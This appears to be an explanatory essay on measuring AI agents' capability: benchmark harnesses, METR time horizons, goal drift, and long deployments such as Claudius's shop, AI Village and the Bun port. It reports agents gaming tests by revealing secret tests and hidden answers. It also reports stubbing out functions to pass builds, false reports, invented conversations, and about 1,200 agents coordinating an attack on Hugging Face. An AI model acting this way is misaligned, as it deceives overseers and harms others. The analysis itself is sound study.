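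ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, calls its scaffolds harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version.

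| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. With the setting held constant, the adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort, 45 at high and 80 at low. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

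On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast, so more computation does not explain the adapter's higher scores. A character who loses his reasoning after each move spends much of his effort working out again what he already knew about the game. That would also explain why more reasoning helped so much in the Standard harness. With the adapter, scores are too close to 100% to show much benefit from more reasoning, even if there is one.

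OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages, which contained the record of the model's earlier moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

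OpenAI has an obvious interest in attributing a low score to the harness, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also support that explanation. OpenAI reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the history well both helped, but it gives no separate scores for them. The adapter also combines the two changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain.

The model matters too. Many people, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, but TNW later warned that this comparison mixes two tests. In the Standard harness, the newer model raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. Better weights therefore improved the score greatly even with poor memory, and better memory accounted for most of the remaining gain.

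Astra's notes in the Standard harness were unusually compact, with an invented shorthand for the position of objects, the controls and the order of planned moves. One entry was "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In another scaffold, PRO-LONG, it could also run its own programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what it saw. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The test isn't equivalent to the one people took, since they had neither a scratch pad nor a way to run code.

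ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and definite goals, and repeating an action has a predictable effect. A palace is less predictable, and notes about it go out of date when the guards change shifts.

### Scaffolds for software tasks

METR compared its own scaffolds with commercial ones on software tasks and detected no difference in results. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. Claude Code and Codex are the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Both have elaborate prompts and to-do lists for long tasks, and Claude Code can also start helper agents.

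To see whether the differences could be due to chance, METR resampled the data many times and compared the results in each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably no better and may have been worse. Raising Opus 4.5's token limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million hardly changed its result.

Some of the errors came from using Codex, which is mostly a tool for people who check on the work, in runs that had no user. GPT-5 often finished these runs by offering to do more if the user wanted. METR also notes that its versions of the commercial scaffolds were rough, and that a model specially trained for Codex might use it better than GPT-5 did.

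The two sets of results are compatible if a scaffold matters most when it removes something the model needs. A loop that discards the model's reasoning after every move can lower its score by dozens of points. Once an agent can see its results, run programs and remember what it has done, extra planning prompts and helpers may add very little. This is an inference from results on different models and tasks, and a direct test would remove and restore one feature at a time. A scaffold can also add something the network lacks, as when search made the chess program Allie much stronger with the same weights.

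### Measuring the length of tasks

METR reports its results as time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because scores on separate benchmarks are hard to compare and models soon reach the top of each one. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model would complete in half of its attempts. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

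METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages their times, then runs each agent six times on every task. It fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

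The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success, and the professionals begin with as little background knowledge as the agent. So METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project may need much less time.

Long tasks are expensive to build and to time, so there are few of them, and METR's main task suite became too easy for the best models in 2026. In May, METR added a notice that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Estimates below that limit were also very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human completion times for many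 of the long tasks were guessed rather than measured.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, its estimates rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and 55% for GPT-5, although neither model had changed.

### Reliability

A character who must not fail needs a stricter standard than one who can fail half the time. On the old suite, METR's time-horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives a wide interval around the 50% estimate, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

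The gap between 289 and 27 is larger than steady wear would produce. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task. Its probability of success then halves with every 289 minutes:

P(success) = 2^(−t/289).

Setting this to 0.8 gives t = 289 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 93 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is less than a third of that. For GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the same calculation predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR's figure is 25 minutes, according to the forum user tdko.

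These agents do worse on short tasks than they would if their failure rate were constant. Their failures seem to depend heavily on the task. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This pattern limits how much choosing the best of several attempts can help. If the agent can never do a third of the tasks, no number of attempts will take it above two-thirds, whereas 16 attempts and a perfect scorer would solve 99.998% of tasks if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. A handful of runs can't prove that an agent will never succeed, but one that has failed the same task six times probably needs a different method.

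The scale itself accounts for some of the gap. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as those that take 30, while difficulty rose in a nearly straight line outside that range. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of both models fall inside the flat range, where a small change in ability can move the horizon a long way, so 27 minutes is weak evidence about exactly how unreliable Opus 4.5 is.

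### When cheating counts as success

GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR (2026) scored its cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In some runs, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run in ReAct.

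METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives the figure of more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

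The disagreement is partly about what the agent's goal is. Stealing the answers is an effective way to get a passing score, but it may do nothing to produce working software. A measure of the agent's optimization power therefore has to state whether it ranks outcomes by the score or by how well the software works. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so a change of scaffold could affect a score by changing how likely the agent is to cheat, as well as how skilled it is.

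Selection makes the problem worse, because a scaffold that keeps whichever attempt passes the tests will keep attempts that pass by cheating, and the more attempts it runs, the more of these it will find.

### Work that a program cannot score

Most goals have no automatic test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Progress continued on tasks that a program can check, but the models were weaker where success required judgement. For example, the models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

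OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded without help at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites such figures as evidence that time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. He argues that tests with mechanical scoring favour tidy tasks. METR had similarly found that its agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met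 the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Naam's criticism is fair if a 12-hour horizon is taken to mean 12 hours of an experienced employee's work. It is less damaging to the horizon as a way to compare models on the same tasks. For a simulated character, the measured limit is much higher where the world gives quick, clear feedback. For example, a minister trying to open a safe finds out at once whether the combination worked, while one deciding which duke to trust may not know for years whether the choice was right.

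### Whether the goal survives

Better memory does little for a character who loses track of his goal. Goal drift is a gradual move away from the goal in the original instructions. Persona drift is a gradual change in a character's traits or manner, as when a stern minister becomes as obliging as the Assistant. That change may not hurt his search for the missing grain, but it could make him fail if his task is to keep a secret from a friendly visitor.

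Arike and colleagues (2025), in a *Technical Report* on goal drift, measured whether agents kept to their goals over more than 100,000 tokens. Some agents faced competing goals in their environment. Others spent part of the task on a different goal as a means to their original one, and the researchers tested whether they would return to it. The researchers compared the agents' behaviour with a neutral baseline to avoid mistaking ordinary errors for a change of goal.

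All the agents tended to drift more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and the environment put pressure on them. Further tests suggested that they drifted because they copied more patterns from the context as it grew longer. One would expect a simulator to behave this way, because it continues the text it has, and after 100,000 tokens most of that text is the agent's own past behavior.

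A long record of behaviour could outweigh an instruction. Suppose the prompt makes it 1,000 times more likely that a trader wants profit than that he wants something else. Suppose also that each trade that sacrifices profit is twice as likely if he wants something else. Ten such trades multiply the odds that he wants something else by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the two explanations about equally likely. A model that predicts the eleventh trade will then give weight to both. These numbers are invented, and real models may give instructions special weight that past behaviour can't easily overcome.

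Newer agents seem to stick to their instructions better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents in a stock-trading simulation where they had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. Recent models kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often adopted the drift and failed to correct it.

That exception matters for scaffolds, which often pass work between models. A cheap model may handle the routine steps and a stronger one take over when the task gets difficult, or a helper may report back to the agent that started it. The stronger model receives the history and may carry over the weaker model's interpretation of the character's goal. If that interpretation is wrong, the stronger model could apply its greater ability to a goal the character doesn't have.

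After his goal drifts, the trader may pursue the new one just as competently. Measuring his power against the original goal would then show a loss, while measuring it against the new goal would show a gain. An experimenter who saw only falling profits could easily confuse this drift with withheld effort.

A goal can also change when an agent's history is summarized. If the king told the minister to find the missing grain without alarming the cook, a summary that says "find the missing grain" omits the condition. The compaction in ARC-AGI-3 evidently preserved what Astra needed, since it had to work out the aim of each game and still scored above 96% at every setting. But a player gets new confirmation of the aim with each level reached, while the minister would find no reminder about the cook in the ledgers. A scaffold can guard against this by putting the king's exact words into every prompt,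 although the inherited-drift result suggests that a model may still follow a misleading history over a clear instruction.

Drift also limits characters with harmful goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that deceptive agents currently pose less risk because it is difficult to pursue a goal steadily over a long context. A plotter whose plan takes three months of deception has to remain a plotter through thousands of prompts, most of them full of his own loyal-sounding letters. If he copies the pattern in those letters, he may become as loyal as he pretended to be. The memory improvements that help the minister trace the grain would also make this failure less likely.

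## Characters observed in long-running deployments

Most agent tests end within hours, and a program scores them. In a few public projects, however, a character has pursued a goal for days or months while interacting with people who could help, distract or exploit it.

### The shopkeeper Claudius

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had a character run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The character, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. In its prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

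The scaffold let Claudius search the web, keep notes, set checkout prices, and deal with customers in the office chat. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money. Anthropic traces the steepest loss to a batch of metal cubes that Claudius priced below what it had paid. Claudius also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. With a discount that size, a shop has to price goods a third above cost to break even. When a customer questioned the policy, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

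Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made Claudius too willing to give customers what they asked for. That would explain the discounts, but not why it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online. Selling the drinks would have pleased the customer and made $85. The model could almost certainly compare the two prices, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain it either.

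On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then wrote a note about an invented meeting with Anthropic's security staff in which it learned that the confusion was an April Fool's joke. After that it returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know why the episode began or ended.

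Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then Sonnet 4.5) and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, check suppliers' websites in a browser and collect payment before ordering. The business rarely lost money in a week, and it opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic says one of the changes that helped most was a simple procedure requiring Claudius to look up the price and delivery time, instead of guessing them, before answering a request for a new product.

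Adding a manager helped much less. Anthropic put a chief executive called Seymour Cash, a character running on the same model, in charge of Claudius to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved about 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers, though Claudius chose which requests to pass on and may have passed on the reasonable ones. In one message, Cash put the gap to its revenue target at $12,287.25, although the other figures in the message imply $12,350.80.

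Claudius still depended on people, who checked its purchases and stacked the shelves. They also stopped it from hiring a security guard for less than the minimum wage, and from agreeing to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, the reporters found more ways to get goods for free.

### Two fundraisers in AI Village

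AI Village is a public project in which several agents, each with its own computer, share a chat room and work towards a common goal. In 2025 its organisers asked four agents to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the agents ran for about two hours a day over 30 days and raised $1,481 for one charity and $503 for another. Altogether, they raised about $8 per agent per hour.

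Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the most useful work, including setting up the first donation page and a Twitter account. The organisers replaced the other three models during the run. GPT-4o kept pausing itself, so they replaced it with GPT-4.1 on the twelfth day. GPT-4.1 stayed active, but it wrote so many false reports and unused documents that the organisers asked it to pause.

Viewers could talk to the agents, which both helped and hurt. One person pointed out that Claude was trying to thank donors at an email address it had made up. Others got the agents to make computer games or give maths lessons in Spanish. Reddit suspended o1's account because it was a bot.

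In April 2026 the organisers set the same goal for stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These agents raised $510, about a quarter of the earlier total and a tenth of the $5,000 goal on the donation page (AI Village, 2026). In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a loss of human interest, because viewers could no longer join the chat and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The organisers had also forbidden the agents to contact strangers without approval.

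The agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents rather than people. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments, which used a lot of computation and had very little effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on such sites were repeating themselves, and noted which threads to avoid. When the software compressed Gemini's memory, the note became a warning that those threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation".

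Wrong beliefs about their situation also held the agents back. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that the agents thought the 2025 total was only $232 and celebrated beating it. An organiser corrected them 12 days into the campaign. GPT-5.4 started a YouTube channel only after a human supporter told it that it could. The same person found faults in the campaign's website and suggested that the agents make a game.

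### Truth Terminal and its followers

Truth Terminal attracted far more money in 2024, but its operator and followers had a much larger part in the result. Andy Ayrey built the bot, which posted on the social network X. Blockworks traces it to Infinite Backrooms, a project in which two AI instances talked to each other endlessly. Unlike Claudius, the bot had no profit target, but it did seek funding. The Defiant reported that the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin after an exchange of posts.

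The bot later endorsed GOAT, a joke cryptocurrency that someone else had launched. About a week afterwards, GOAT's total market value was almost $300 million, and the bot's wallet held more than $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

Ayrey controlled the wallet. In The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, he says the bot wrote all its own posts and he did not put messages into its prompts. But Blockworks notes that he approved the posts before they appeared, which is a form of selection. Nous Research points out that when someone has to copy and post the bot's outputs by hand, outsiders cannot rule out that a human is making the decisions.

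Followers also helped. Hundreds of people had pitched their own coins to the bot for months, and buyers then raised the price of the one it endorsed. That support weakened when a typo in one post made people doubt that an AI had written it, and GOAT's price fell from $0.40 to $0.20 in a day. BeInCrypto reports that the price recovered to $0.33 after Ayrey explained that language models are "simulators" and can reproduce human errors.

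Luck could also explain part of the result. GOAT was competing with millions of other joke coins, and a few of those would probably have become valuable without any optimization.

### A software port in 11 days

In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner had copies of Claude translate Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) puts the original at 535,496 lines. The port took 11 days and about 50 workflows in Claude Code, with up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 running at once. By the end, the new version passed Bun's whole test suite on six platforms. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the result.

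The workflows used the same weights for characters with opposed goals. One copy wrote the code with the goal of getting it accepted. At least two others saw only the finished change, without the writer's reasoning, and had to look for reasons it was wrong. Another copy then applied the corrections. Sumner mentions three bugs that the reviewers caught in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. But he gives no results for the same workflow without reviewers.

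The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The copies produced 690 million output tokens, about 680 for each of the 1,009,272 lines added in the final change. A line of code rarely takes more than a few dozen tokens, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning, reviews and discarded versions.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. He monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days. About two minutes into the first full run, the copies of Claude began interfering with each other's unsaved work, and he had to restrict the commands they could use. Later, some copies got the program to compile by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long justification, and the problem stopped within hours. The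 port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed.

Gergely argues in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a similar project would need a motivated engineer who knows the code, an extremely good test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on an uncertain result. Bun's tests contained more than a million checks and worked for both languages, so the agents had the clear feedback that Claudius and the fundraisers lacked.

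The new version went into use. Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy of Claude Code. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026), a critical blog post from the week after the merge, calls the port a bad decision but concedes that it was probably too early to judge.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an even larger incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board on which agents coordinated a several-day attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

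### Changing one part and keeping the character

Several of these projects replaced part of the system while the character kept the same role and goal.

| Project | Main change | Result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius, second phase | Newer models, tools and procedures | Weeks with a loss became rare | Customers tired of asking for discounts |
| Claudius under Cash | A manager on the same model | Fewer discounts, more refunds and credits | Prompts and tools |
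| AI Village, 2025 | GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o | More activity, little of it useful | The stage of the campaign |
| AI Village, 2026 | Stronger models, no viewers in the chat | $510 instead of $1,984 | Public interest and outreach rules |
| Bun port | A stricter rule for reviewers | Empty stand-ins disappeared within hours | Probably little |

The two fundraisers show how misleading such comparisons can be. The newer models raised only a quarter as much money, although they produced better websites and a promotional video. The loss of human contact probably outweighed any gain from using newer models. Tekofsky compares the project to anthropology and warns that it is not a laboratory experiment.

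The change to the Bun reviewers is better evidence of cause and effect, because the weights stayed the same and the behaviour changed within hours. The improvement in Claudius is harder to explain, because Anthropic kept changing the system and there was no clear boundary between the phases. The new procedure may have mattered most, but a newer model may also have been better at following it.

### Why a case rarely isolates a cause

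A successful case proves that a particular combination of model, scaffold and people can produce a result. It gives little idea of how often the same combination would fail, partly because people are more likely to write about successes. Suppose 100 teams attempt a port like Bun's and 10 succeed. If nine of the successful teams publish an account but only one in ten of the unsuccessful teams does, readers will see nine successes and nine failures, and could conclude that the method works half the time when it works a tenth of the time. Anthropic and AI Village reduce this problem by publishing their failures too.

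None of these projects had a control run, a second attempt under the same conditions with one thing changed. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an experiment that came closer. Two teams of Anthropic employees without robotics expertise carried out tasks with a robot dog, and only one team could use Claude. That team got more done and worked faster. This is much better evidence that the model made a difference than the other projects provide, but with only two teams, some of the gap may be due to differences between their members.

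Anthropic could have tried something similar with Claudius by giving the new tools to the New York shop first and the London shop later. If profits rose in each city soon after the shop there got the tools, a general change in customers' behaviour would be unlikely to explain the increase.

The attribution problem is worse in deployments than in tests because people contribute at many points. In the Bun port, they supplied the translation rules, daily corrections and a test suite built over years. Measuring how much Sumner's supervision added would require repeating the port with the same model and tests but no engineer watching, which might cost another $165,000.
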